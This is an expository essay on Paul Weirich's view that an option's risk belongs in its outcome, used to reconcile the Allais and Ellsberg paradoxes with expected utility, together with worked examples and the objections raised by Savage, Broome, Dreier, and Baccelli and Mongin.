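# Paul Weirich on counting risk as a consequence, and the Allais paradox

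## Expected utility and the Allais paradox

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when the results of each option are uncertain. Its standard rule, to maximize expected utility, is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices, now called the Allais paradox, that many people find sensible but that violate the rule if the results are only sums of money. The philosopher Paul Weirich holds that the choices can be rational and the rule correct, because an option's risk is itself part of its result.

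### Options, states and outcomes

An option is something the agent can choose to do. A state is one way the world might be, for all the agent knows. An outcome is what results if the agent takes a given option in a given state. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) illustrates these terms with a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. If the cook breaks the sixth egg into the bowl, the outcome is a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five but leaves a saucer to wash.

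Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. Suppose the six-egg omelet has utility 10, the same omelet with a saucer to wash 9, a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash 7, and no omelet 0. Suppose also that the egg is good with probability 0.9. Then:

- Bowl: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0
- Saucer: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8

The cook should use the bowl. If the probability of a good egg drops to 0.8, the totals become 8.0 and 8.6, and the cook should use the saucer. In general, where p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(o) is the utility of the outcome o that the option has in that state, the expected utility of the option is

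EU = p(s₁)u(o₁) + p(s₂)u(o₂) + … + p(sₙ)u(oₙ).

Theorists disagree about what utility numbers represent. Many economists treat them only as a convenient summary of the agent's preferences. Others think they measure something real, such as strength of desire, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts both Allais and Weirich among these. On either view, the scale has no natural zero or unit, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales for temperature, so we can give one outcome a utility of 0 and measure the rest from there.

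The theory can also start from preferences and derive utilities from them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, and then Savage, proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, there are utilities for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Savage's proof also yields the agent's probabilities. Such a result is called a representation theorem. If no utilities fit someone's preferences, that person violates at least one of the axioms. In the Allais paradox, one axiom in particular is suspect.

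### The sure-thing principle

A businessman is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election will affect its value. He concludes that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage, who gave this example, called the underlying idea the sure-thing principle, and he knew of hardly any other principle of decision that "finds such ready acceptance".

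The axiom he drew from it is more exact. If two options have the same outcome as each other in every state outside some event E, the agent's preference between them should depend only on what they yield if E happens. Replacing the outcomes they share outside E with other shared outcomes should not change the preference. The rationale is that if E does not happen, the choice makes no difference, so the agent can ignore that case.

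Von Neumann–Morgenstern theory has a similar axiom, independence, which concerns lotteries described only by the probabilities of their prizes, not by states. Under independence, an agent who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after each has been mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. The two axioms are not mathematically equivalent, and Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out that philosophers who present the Allais gambles as a table of states have switched from independence to the sure-thing principle without saying so. They don't object to the substitution, since it is now so common, and it makes the conflict much easier to see.

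### The four gambles

Allais stated his gambles in millions of francs. In the dollar version that is now usual, the agent first chooses between A and B:

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

Separately, the agent chooses between C and D:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing.

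Many people choose A over B because the possibility of a larger prize doesn't seem worth a small chance of ending up with nothing. Many of the same people choose D over C, since the chances of winning are nearly equal and D's prize is five times as large.

Savage's way of laying out the gambles was to imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, of which one will come up.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
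|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

On tickets 12 to 100, A and B have the same outcome, and so do C and D. On tickets 1 to 11, A has the same outcomes as C, and B has the same outcomes as D. The choice between A and B therefore differs from the choice between C and D only in the shared outcome in the last column. By the sure-thing principle, that outcome should not matter, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

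The same result comes out of the expected-utility formula. Set u($0) = 0. If the agent prefers A to B, then

u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m),

and subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m).

But the expected utility of C is 0.11u($1m) and that of D is 0.10u($5m). If the agent prefers D to C, then

0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m),

which is the same inequality turned round. To prefer A to B, the agent must value $5 million at less than 1.1 times the value of $1 million. To prefer D to C, the agent must value it at more than 1.1 times. No utility function for money can do both.

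The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the Allais pattern to most people, which is probably too strong. Philippe Mongin, in *The Allais paradox* (2019), reviews five experiments from 1968 to 1979, the largest with 72 subjects. Across these experiments, between 27% and 61% of subjects made choices that no utility function fits. The highest figure comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had chosen their sums and probabilities carefully, and the other results mostly lie between 27% and 42%. Nearly all the people who depart from expected utility here do so in Allais's direction. Very few choose B and C, the other pair that no utility function allows, which would be odd if the departures were only due to carelessness.

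### Why diminishing marginal utility does not help

Economists have an old and successful explanation of why people avoid gambles. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli imagined a pauper with a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but the pauper could reasonably sell it for 9,000. Bernoulli explained this by what is now called the diminishing marginal utility of money, which means that an extra ducat is worth less to a person the more ducats they already have.

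A textbook chapter, *Risk*, describes a lottery with an 80% chance of nothing and a 20% chance of £1,000, which pays £200 on average. Someone for whom £100 has utility 1 and £1,000 has utility 4 gives the lottery an expected utility of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and so would rather have £100 for certain. Economists call such a person risk-averse, and this preference is consistent with the expected-utility rule.

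The Allais choices cannot be explained in the same way, by supposing that the first million matters far more to the agent than the next four. The proof above already excludes this explanation, because it makes no assumption about how utility rises with money. Let u($1m) = 1. If the second, third, fourth and fifth millions add almost nothing, so that u($5m) = 1.05, the agent should choose A and C. If they add more, so that u($5m) = 2, the agent should choose B and D. No value of u($5m) makes the agent prefer both A and D, the pair of preferences that creates the paradox.

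A more general complaint is that diminishing marginal utility has little to do with risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy a second cup just as much as the first, but hates to give up a guaranteed cup for a chance of more. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin-flip between two cups and none, but the first does so because of how coffee affects them, and the second because they dislike risk itself, which is risk aversion in the sense that matters for Weirich. If the theory can vary only the utilities of cups of coffee, it has to describe both drinkers in the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

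Explaining all caution by the shape of the utility curve also has strange consequences at high stakes. Suppose that an expected-utility maximizer would turn down, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that this person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. The result depends partly on the assumption that the person would refuse the small bet at any level of wealth, but it still means that an ordinary kind of caution about small bets implies an absurd refusal of large ones.

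### What Allais was arguing

Later researchers, especially Kahneman and Tversky, used the paradox as evidence that expected utility fails to predict what people do. Allais was concerned instead with how a *rational* person behaves under risk, as the title of his article, *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (Allais 1953), indicates. Mongin examined the proceedings of the May 1952 Paris conference where Allais met the American defenders of expected utility, and found that almost nobody there defended the rule as a description of real behavior. Paul Samuelson, one of its keenest advocates, openly gave up that claim and defended the rule as a standard for rational choice. Merely showing that people break the rule would therefore have added nothing new, so Allais needed to show that a reasonable person could break it after careful thought.

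Allais gave two reasons why such a person might, one of which is the value of certainty. A is the only option of the four that guarantees anything, and it guarantees a fortune. A very prudent person may well refuse to give that up. Neither C nor D guarantees anything, so the same person can try for the larger prize. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, Allais (1988) called this a "preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty" and said that the paradox was only apparent.

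Allais's other reason is that a person cannot judge what a 1% chance of nothing is worth without looking at the other 99%. Ticket 1 brings nothing under both B and D. Under B it is the only losing ticket in a gamble that otherwise pays at least a million, whereas under D it is one of ninety losing tickets and makes little difference. Allais made this point about a similar example and only sometimes about the paradox itself, but Baccelli and Mongin think it the deeper of his two reasons. It is certainly the more general, because it also applies where no option is certain. Experiments give it some support. In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson still found Allais-style choices when they replaced the sure million with a suitable gamble.

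This second reason conflicts directly with the sure-thing principle. Savage argued that the agent can ignore tickets 12 to 100 because only one ticket will come up, and if it is one of those, the choice makes no difference. Allais could accept this and still reply that the agent chooses before the draw, when any of the hundred tickets could come up, and that how safe the choice is depends on all of them. Mongin judges that the two reasons, taken alone, defend the Allais choices against the charge of irrationality but do not show that anyone who follows expected utility is making a mistake. That seems right, because a person who doesn't care about certainty has no reason to give anything up for it.

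### Three ways to respond

One response is to call the preferences irrational, as Savage came to do. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Allais put the choices to him over lunch at the Paris conference, and Savage picked the pair that contradicts his own axiom. He later worked through the ticket table, set aside tickets 12 to 100, and asked himself only whether he would give up an outright gift of the smaller prize for a ten-to-one chance of the larger. He decided he would not, so he kept his preference for A and switched from D to C, writing that he had "corrected an error".

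But Savage wrote that anyone who still held both preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the principle. Some people do keep both. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 subjects a written argument against whichever choices they had first made, then let them choose again, and 17 ended up with the Allais pair. Other experiments of the period found some movement towards expected utility after discussion. The samples are small and the results are mixed, but they do not suggest that everyone who reflects will agree with Savage that the preferences are mistaken.

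Another response is to change the rule. Allais wanted a rule that evaluates an option by both the average of its possible utilities and how widely they spread around that average.

The remaining response keeps both the preferences and the rule, and describes the outcomes more fully. The table lists "$0" under ticket 1 for both B and D, but only someone who chose B has ended up with nothing after passing up a certain million. If the agent cares about that difference, the two outcomes can have different utilities, and the derivation above fails because it relied on a single value for u($0).

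Many who respond in this way point to a feeling, usually regret. *Risk* presents a case that challenges their response. The draw will take place after the agent's death, and the money will go to the agent's children, who will never hear about the gamble. Nobody will feel regret, yet a cautious agent might still choose A and D. Weirich also redescribes the outcomes, but he adds the risk the agent took in choosing the option, which is there whether or not anyone regrets the choice afterwards.

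## How Weirich puts risk into the outcome

In *Expected Utility and Risk* (1986), Weirich argues that resolving the Allais paradox requires attention to a kind of risk that comes from the range of utilities an option might yield. In *Risk's Place in Decision Rules* (2001), he explains what he means by risk, answers objections to counting it as part of an outcome, and extends the approach to agents who don't know the probabilities.

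### Risk and comprehensive outcomes

Weirich counts an option as risky if its outcome is uncertain and some possible outcome is good or bad. This is broader than ordinary usage, in which an option is risky only if it might turn out badly. In *Expected Utility's Promotion*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Decision Space*, he defines risk as "the epistemic possibility of gain or loss". "Epistemic" means that the possibility depends on what the agent knows. If a coin has already landed under a cup, a bet on it is still a risk for someone who hasn't looked. Risk also depends on the agent's own probabilities and utilities, so two people who accept the same gamble may run different risks. In *Rational Responses to Risks* (2020), Weirich distinguishes the chance of a bad event from the risk of an act, which is the volatility of the act's possible outcomes. His treatment of the Allais paradox relies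 on the risk of an act.

One of the main objections to expected utility, as Weirich presents it, is that this kind of risk disappears when we divide an option into states. Under option B, each ticket pays nothing, $1 million or $5 million, and none of these sums is risky in itself. The risk depends on the whole set of possible results, so a calculation that takes them one at a time seems bound to leave it out.

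For Weirich, a sum of money is only part of an outcome. He takes an option's outcome to be "the possible world that would be realized if the option were realized", where a possible world is a complete way for things to be. If ticket 50 comes up, someone who chose A and someone who chose B both have $1 million, but only the person who chose B took a risk to get it. Their narrow outcomes, which include only money, are the same, but their comprehensive outcomes differ. An agent who dislikes risk will assign different utilities to those comprehensive outcomes.

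Weirich argues for using comprehensive outcomes because the calculation is supposed to measure how much an option is worth to the agent. If the outcomes omit something the agent cares about, the result is an unreliable guide to that worth. In the example of the cook with the uncertain egg, the chance of a good egg was 0.9, and the bowl scored 9.0 to the saucer's 8.8. Having to wash the saucer took 1 off the value of either omelet. If the outcomes omitted the washing-up, the saucer would score 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, and the cook would wrongly choose it. The cook has to wash the saucer whether or not the egg is good, and Weirich treats risk in much the same way, as something that comes with the option in every state.

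He also argues more generally that any reason to choose one option over another, unless it merely breaks a tie, is a reason to prefer that option. So if expected utilities are to match preferences, such a reason must affect either the probabilities or the utilities of the outcomes. This step works well if utility measures everything the agent wants, but a critic who thinks utility should measure only how good a result is, however it came about, will reject it. In *Risk as a Consequence* (2016), Weirich later returned to the question of which consequences belong in an evaluation.

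### Risk and regret

The textbook chapter *Risk* calls a redescription of an outcome "local" if it adds only effects of the choice, such as a feeling of regret, rather than facts about how the result came about. Weirich's outcomes are not local, because they include having taken a risky option, which is not a further effect of taking it. Many decision theorists, especially outside philosophy, assume that outcomes must be local. The chapter suggests this is partly because "utility" originally meant something like pleasure or welfare.

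The distinction also affects how large a drawback must be to make A better than B. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million utility 1, and $5 million utility 1.2. On money alone, A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 1.01. Suppose that B's only other drawback is regret on ticket 1. Since that ticket has a probability of 1%, the regret would have to lower utility by more than 1 unit to make A better, which is more than the loss of the million itself. But if the agent dislikes B's risk, that dislike lowers the utility of B's outcome on all hundred tickets, so a reduction of slightly more than 0.01 on each is enough.

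### The Allais choices with risk included

The following calculation is an illustration and not Weirich's own. It assumes that risk takes the same amount of utility off every outcome of an option. Call this amount r(A) for option A, r(B) for option B, and so on. The expected utility of each option then falls by exactly that amount, and the agent prefers A to B if

u($1m) − r(A) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m) − r(B).

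Let d = 0.10u($5m) − 0.11u($1m). The inequality then simplifies to r(B) − r(A) > d. In the same way, the agent prefers D to C if

0.10u($5m) − r(D) > 0.11u($1m) − r(C),

which simplifies to r(D) − r(C) < d. The common Allais preferences therefore hold exactly when

r(D) − r(C) < d < r(B) − r(A).

When the agent considers only money, B has the same advantage, d, over A as D has over C. An agent can prefer A to B and D to C if the risk added by moving from A to B outweighs d, but the risk added by moving from C to D does not. If the agent gives risk no weight, the condition becomes 0 < d < 0, which is the original contradiction.

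To put numbers on this, we need a measure of risk. One simple choice is the standard deviation of utility, a statistical measure of how widely the possible utilities spread around their average. Suppose the agent deducts 0.1 times the standard deviation from every outcome. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, as before, d is 0.01 and the results are:

| Option | Expected utility of the money | Standard deviation | Expected utility with risk included |
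|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| B | 1.010 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| C | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.079 |
| D | 0.120 | 0.360 | 0.084 |

The agent now prefers A to B and D to C, while still maximizing expected utility. Going from A to B raises the standard deviation by 0.118, compared with 0.047 for going from C to D. This fits Allais's remark that a losing ticket matters more when nearly all the others win.

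With these utilities, the agent has the Allais preferences only if the weight is between about 0.085 and 0.212, a range that includes the 0.1 used here. Below that range, the agent cares too little about risk to choose A, and chooses B and D. Above it, the agent is too cautious to accept D's extra risk, and chooses A and C.

The same weight, 0.1, can also account for the simpler version of the paradox in *Expected Utility's Promotion*. The agent prefers $3,000 for sure to a 4/5 chance of $4,000, but prefers a 1/5 chance of $4,000 to a 1/4 chance of $3,000. Suppose that $3,000 has utility 1 and $4,000 has utility 1.3. Then the sure $3,000 scores 1.000 and the 4/5 chance of $4,000 scores 0.988, while the 1/5 chance of $4,000 scores 0.208 and the 1/4 chance of $3,000 scores 0.207. The scores match both preferences, though the second margin is tiny.

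Standard deviation is still a crude measure of what people dislike about risk. Suppose someone offers the agent a free ticket with a 0.5% chance of a prize of utility 1 and no possibility of loss. Its expected utility before the deduction is 0.005 and its standard deviation is about 0.071. With a weight of 0.1, the total is about −0.002, so the agent turns the ticket down. The agent would refuse any such ticket with less than about a 1% chance of winning, however large the prize, because the expected utility and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to the prize's utility.

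The problem gets worse if the agent values $5 million more highly. If its utility is 2 instead of 1.2, the weight has to lie between about 0.282 and 0.313 to produce the Allais preferences, and the agent would then refuse a free 7% chance of any prize. This is because standard deviation counts an unexpectedly good result against a gamble as much as an unexpectedly bad one. Weirich does not commit himself to this measure, and the condition on r above doesn't depend on it. But it is easier to show that some deduction would fit the Allais preferences than to find one that also gives sensible advice about other choices.

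### Double counting

Some theorists object that the expected-utility rule already accounts for risk, so including risk in the outcomes counts it twice. Weirich replies that risk is plainly part of what a person gets by choosing a risky option, and that the argument for the rule requires outcomes to include everything relevant. The probabilities give the weight of each outcome but don't show whether the agent minds the risk.

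Whether this reply succeeds depends on where the utilities of money come from. The person who would rather have £100 for certain than a 20% chance of £1,000 may simply dislike the risk. In that case, an economist who attributes the choice to diminishing marginal utility has already built the dislike into the utilities of money, and deducting r as well would count it twice. Weirich's definition of risk aversion avoids this double counting, but his approach then needs a way to measure how much a person values money without simply inferring it from their choices between gambles.

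### Circularity

Another objection is that the definitions are circular. To find an outcome's utility, the agent must know how risky the option is, which requires already knowing the utilities of the option's outcomes. Weirich accepts that each depends on the other, but says that in normal cases they reach an equilibrium, meaning a set of utilities that doesn't change when the agent takes into account the risk those utilities create.

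When risk is measured by standard deviation, the equilibrium is immediate, because taking the same amount off every outcome leaves the spread between them unchanged. The standard deviation of B is 0.118 both before and after the deduction, so the agent doesn't need to recalculate anything.

With other measures of risk, the deduction can fail to settle. Suppose an agent has a target of 5 units of utility and measures an option's risk by its average shortfall from that target. A coin flip between 0 and 10 has an average shortfall of 2.5, since the 0 misses the target by 5 and the 10 doesn't miss it. If the agent deducts twice the shortfall, the outcomes become −5 and 5. The average shortfall is now 5, so the agent must deduct 10 from the original outcomes, which leaves −10 and 0. That makes the shortfall 10 and the deduction 20, and the deduction keeps growing without end. An agent who deducts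 only half the shortfall reaches an equilibrium, with a deduction of about 1.67.

For abnormal cases, Weirich proposes accepting any option that is best under at least one of the utility assignments in the unstable cycle. This could help an agent who alternates between a few assignments. It doesn't help in the example above, because the deductions keep growing instead of forming a cycle. A defender could reasonably reply that nobody's dislike of risk works like that, but the example still shows that not every measure of risk can go into an outcome.

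### A mean-risk rule alongside expected utility

A mean-risk rule evaluates an option by its average result and its risk, as Allais wanted. Some theorists have proposed replacing expected utility with such a rule because they think expected utility neglects attitudes to risk. In 1987 Weirich argued that mean-risk rules and expected utility are compatible, and proposed a mean-risk rule to use alongside the expected-utility rule.

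The table above shows how expected utility with comprehensive outcomes can agree with a mean-risk rule with narrow ones. The first method deducts 0.012 from each of B's outcomes and then takes the average. The second averages the money utilities and then deducts 0.012. Either way, B scores 0.998.

Weirich's own rule is comparative, and he offers only suggestions for turning it into a formula. It covers preferences among options, both in general and supposing that a particular state holds. He defends it with principles about basic intrinsic desires, which are roughly desires for things for their own sake. These principles give the dislike of risk an independent basis, so it is more than a number chosen to fit the Allais preferences.

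### When the probabilities are unknown

The 2001 paper applies the same idea to Daniel Ellsberg's paradox. Weirich's simplified version has two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or green. The first has 50 of each, and the agent knows nothing about the mix in the second. Most people would rather bet $100 on drawing red from the first urn than from the second, and they also prefer the first urn when betting on green.

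If only the money matters, the first preference means that red is more probable in the first urn, and the second means that green is too. But the probabilities of red and green add up to 1 in each urn, so they cannot both be higher in the first.

The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin attribute the preferences to differences in how reliable the probabilities are. An agent might give red a probability of 0.5 in both urns but have evidence for it only in the first. In their decision procedure, the agent starts with every probability assignment that the evidence leaves open and discards the least reliable ones. The agent then finds each option's lowest expected utility under the remaining assignments and picks the option whose minimum is highest. They call this the maximin expected utility rule.

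Suppose winning $100 has utility 1, winning nothing has utility 0, and the agent can say only that the probability of red in the second urn is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the same for green. A bet on either color has a minimum expected utility of 0.3 in the second urn and 0.5 in the first, so the rule recommends the first urn both times.

Weirich agrees that unreliable probabilities create risk but thinks this procedure is too narrow. It does not cover the risk in the Allais paradox, which comes from the range of utilities. If outcomes are only sums of money, the theory also needs separate rules for regret and anything else the agent cares about, and those rules may conflict.

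His alternative comes from the statistician I. J. Good. The agent may have several admissible pairs of probability and utility assignments, and any option with the highest expected utility under at least one pair is a rational choice. Unlike the maximin rule, this rule also covers uncertainty about utilities. Weirich's example is a professor who cannot decide whether she would prefer an administrative job. If she still cannot rank the two jobs after as much reflection as the decision deserves, she may rationally take either.

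If outcomes include only money, Good's rule doesn't explain the Ellsberg preferences. A bet on red from the second urn is better than one from the first if the probability of red in the second urn is 0.7, and worse if it is 0.3, so either bet is rational under the rule. Weirich therefore counts the second urn's extra risk as part of the bet's outcomes, which lowers its expected utility under every probability assignment. He concludes that betting on the first urn has the higher expected utility.

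That follows if the agent settles on 0.5 for both urns, because any extra deduction for the second urn then makes the first urn better. With a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the deduction must be more than 0.2 before the first urn is better under every assignment. If the deduction is only 0.1, the bet on the second urn could still be worth 0.6, and choosing it would still be rational.

Weirich also considers a case where the probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Good's rule seems to let an agent pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying both loses 20 cents for certain. Weirich replies that the agent should keep track of earlier bets and judge new ones by their effect on total wealth.

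This advice is good but not quite enough. After buying the first bet, an agent who uses a probability of 0.4 for rain expects to lose 20 cents anyway, so buying the second looks no worse. To avoid the sure loss, the agent must also compare the two bets together from the start, or keep using the probability that justified the first.

In practice, possible worlds are much harder to evaluate than sums of money. Weirich admits this, but thinks a sound foundation matters more to decision theory than a rule that is easy to apply.

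He also concedes that Good's rule doesn't require any particular way of measuring risk or attitude towards it. The maximin rule requires caution, but Weirich thinks less caution, or even an attraction to risk, may sometimes be reasonable. In his view, expected utility measures how well a choice serves the agent's aims, and a rule about how much to dislike risk would be a rule about the aims themselves. He suspends judgment on what such a rule should be.

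The Allais preferences are therefore rational for someone who dislikes risk to the right degree, but nobody is required to have them. Even choosing B and C together, which very few people do, could be rational for someone who thought D much riskier than C and B hardly riskier than A. This freedom leads critics to charge that the theory forbids nothing.

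## Does redescribing outcomes make the theory empty?

Suppose someone ranks the four Allais gambles in the order C, D, B, A. This person would rather have an 11% chance of $1 million than $1 million for certain. We can make this ranking fit the expected-utility rule by labeling every outcome with the option that produced it, so that "$1 million from A" and "$1 million from C" become different outcomes. Then we give all of C's outcomes a utility of 4, all of D's 3, all of B's 2 and all of A's 1. Each option's expected utility equals the number given to its outcomes, whatever the probabilities are, so the ranking matches the order of expected utilities.

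The same trick works for any ranking, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III*. We can assign the options any numbers that match the agent's ranking, and use any probabilities. There are then endless ways to choose utilities for each option's labelled outcomes so that their average, weighted by the probabilities, equals the option's number. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what the agent believes or wants from the agent's preferences.

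No ranking of X, Y and Z fits the choices of someone who picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, but adding another label to the outcomes removes the conflict. If the description of each outcome includes what else was on the menu, "X when Y was the alternative" can have utility 1 and "X when Z was the alternative" utility 0. Such labels are sometimes sensible. Baccelli and Mongin discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake. When the largest slice is missing, the guest takes the smallest, because the middle one is now the largest on the plate. These choices look inconsistent until we include politeness in the description.

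In 1968 Howard Raiffa described how regret could explain away the Allais paradox, but complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 Amos Tversky wrote that if nothing restricts how we interpret the consequences, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". We could not use it to predict what people choose or to criticize any choice they make.

The earlier calculation with standard deviations does rule out some choices. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 for the three sums, no dislike of risk could make the agent prefer C to A, because A has a much higher expected utility and no risk to deduct. The weights that produce the Allais choices also make a coin flip between $5 million and nothing worth between 0.47 and 0.55, so no weight fits all the choices if the agent also prefers that coin flip to a sure sum with utility 0.58. But these restrictions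 depend on the measure of risk and the weight given to it, and Weirich's general theory fixes neither.

### Which outcomes may count as different

Several philosophers have tried to limit redescription with a principle of individuation, a rule for when two outcomes may count as different. John Broome counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Lara Buchak, who defends a rival to expected utility theory, draws two more principles from the work of James Dreier and Philip Pettit. Dreier's requires that the agent actually prefer one outcome to the other, and Pettit's requires that the outcomes differ in some property the agent wants or wants to avoid.

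Broome's principle excludes the ranking C, D, B, A, assuming we have no reason to value a million more just because it came from C. Whether the principle allows Weirich's outcomes depends on whether it is rational to dislike risk for its own sake, which is much of what Savage and Allais disagreed about. Baccelli and Mongin add that "rational" could mean either that a preference merely fits the agent's other attitudes or that it is justified. If it means justified, we would have to decide whether the guest was right to be polite, and perhaps what justifies politeness at all, before we could say whether the guest chose consistently.

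Dreier objects that preferences that *could* be rationalized need not be rational. Suppose someone doesn't mind risk and chooses A over B because of a slip in arithmetic. A dislike of B's risk would rationalize the choice, but this person has no such dislike.

Dreier suggests finding out people's preferences by asking them. This should work for the cake. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it works for the Allais gambles, since a person may say they would regret choosing B and losing, yet not think of "$0 from B" and "$0 from D" as separate outcomes. They still consider Dreier's principle the best of the three. Pettit's is much the same in practice, because the properties people care about explain their preferences. Broome's can help when a person's reasons are obvious.

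Weirich's view is close to Dreier's and Pettit's. In *Risk as a Consequence*, Weirich counts an event as a relevant consequence only if the agent cares about it. This rules out the label "from C" for nearly everyone, but not for someone who wants, for its own sake, to have chosen C.

### Baccelli and Mongin's test

Baccelli and Mongin think these principles don't address the main problems, because they are applied to each redescription as it stands. For example, the usual account of regret is incomplete. It includes regret when someone chooses B and draws ticket 1, but someone who chooses A should also feel regret if one of tickets 2 to 11 comes up, since B would have paid $5 million. The account also leaves out the formal theories of regret and disappointment, which could be used to work out how these feelings balance.

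Baccelli and Mongin also complain that redescription saves the sure-thing principle only vacuously, because once "$0 from B" and "$0 from D" count as different outcomes, the principle no longer applies to the Allais choices. They would like a redescription under which the principle *requires* someone who prefers A to B to prefer D to C.

They test the strategy by replacing the informal story with a worked-out theory. Under one such theory, the agent should minimize the greatest regret they might feel. With the same utilities as before, the greatest possible regret is 0.2 for A, from missing the larger prize, and 1 for B, from losing the million, so the agent chooses A. C and D differ by the same amounts on the same tickets, so the agent also chooses C. Because regret is calculated ticket by ticket, the shared outcome on tickets 12 to 100 never affects the choice, as the sure-thing principle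 requires.

Disappointment is different because it depends on how a result compares with what the *same* option would have paid on other tickets. Baccelli and Mongin adapt a theory by David Bell, in which the agent deducts more from a result the further it falls below the option's average payout. Getting nothing is $1.39 million below average for B but only $500,000 below for D. They conclude that a very prudent agent, who compares options by their worst outcomes, would choose A and D.

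The second half of that conclusion is wrong. Getting nothing from C is only $110,000 below average, so C's worst outcome is better than D's and the prudent agent chooses A and C. The Allais choices follow if the agent considers every ticket instead of just the worst. Suppose the agent measures disappointment by how far a result's utility falls below the option's average, deducts 0.6 times that shortfall, and takes the expected value. A scores 1.000 and B 0.999, while C scores 0.051 and D 0.055, so the agent chooses A and D.

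So Baccelli and Mongin's broader point still holds. If we change what tickets 12 to 100 pay, we change the option's average and therefore how disappointing ticket 1 is. That violates the sure-thing principle when outcomes are sums of money. The theory of disappointment can therefore produce the Allais choices but can't preserve the principle. The theory of regret preserves the principle but can't produce the Allais choices, unless each gamble has its own independent draw.

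But a redescription can have its own formal theory. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) includes in each outcome what the agent would have received from the other option. The independence axiom can hold for these richer outcomes even where it fails for amounts of money. The paper applies this approach to the version of the paradox with $3,000 and $4,000, and a utility function based on Bell's work yields the choices people commonly make.

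Baccelli and Mongin mention in a footnote that Weirich has a different purpose. He includes risk in outcomes to give a proper account of risk and attitudes to it, not to defend axioms against counterexamples. Their complaint about incompleteness does not apply to him, because he adds risk to every outcome of every option. Their complaint about isolation from formal theory applies only partly, because his mean-risk rule belongs to an established family of theories but he leaves its formula open.

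The charge of vacuity applies to Weirich. Anyone who prefers A and D still violates the sure-thing principle for money. For comprehensive outcomes, the principle has no bearing on these choices, because the outcomes of A and B differ on every ticket. But Weirich is defending the rule to maximize expected utility, which could be correct even if one of the axioms behind it rules out little. He needs to show that the rule itself rules out some preferences.

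### Utilities that come before the choice

In *Risk as a Consequence*, a 2016 draft that he later published, Weirich argues that how broadly we should describe outcomes depends on where probabilities and utilities come from. If we derive them only from the agent's preferences, describing outcomes broadly lets us choose whatever numbers fit. We don't have that freedom if the agent's probabilities and utilities are defined independently of those preferences.

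This answers the construction with C, D, B and A. That construction gave "nothing, from C" a utility of 4 and "$1 million, from A" a utility of 1. Those utilities are wrong for almost any real person, so the ranking doesn't maximize that person's expected utility. Even a single choice can be a mistake under the rule. For example, an agent with the earlier utilities and a weight of 0.1 should not choose B over A.

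Weirich also explains how a risk can be part of a possible world, even though a complete world settles which ticket comes up. He says a broad evaluation takes the perspective of the agent within that world, who chose without knowing which ticket would come up.

Weirich's reply requires utilities to measure something real. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, thinks more philosophers now treat them as constructed from preferences, and anyone who does so cannot accept the reply. Some everyday evidence supports Weirich, since people can often say, without considering any gamble, whether they would enjoy a second cup of coffee as much as the first. Deriving a utility of exactly 1.2 for $5 million from such remarks is much harder, and the verdict on A and B depends on differences of about 0.01.

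Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote the textbook chapter *Risk*, denies that redescription needs any substantial limits. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he accepts that any behavior can fit the expected-utility rule. We can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and that agent would be acting sensibly. He thinks the theory is about how to pursue given goals in light of given information, not which goals to have.

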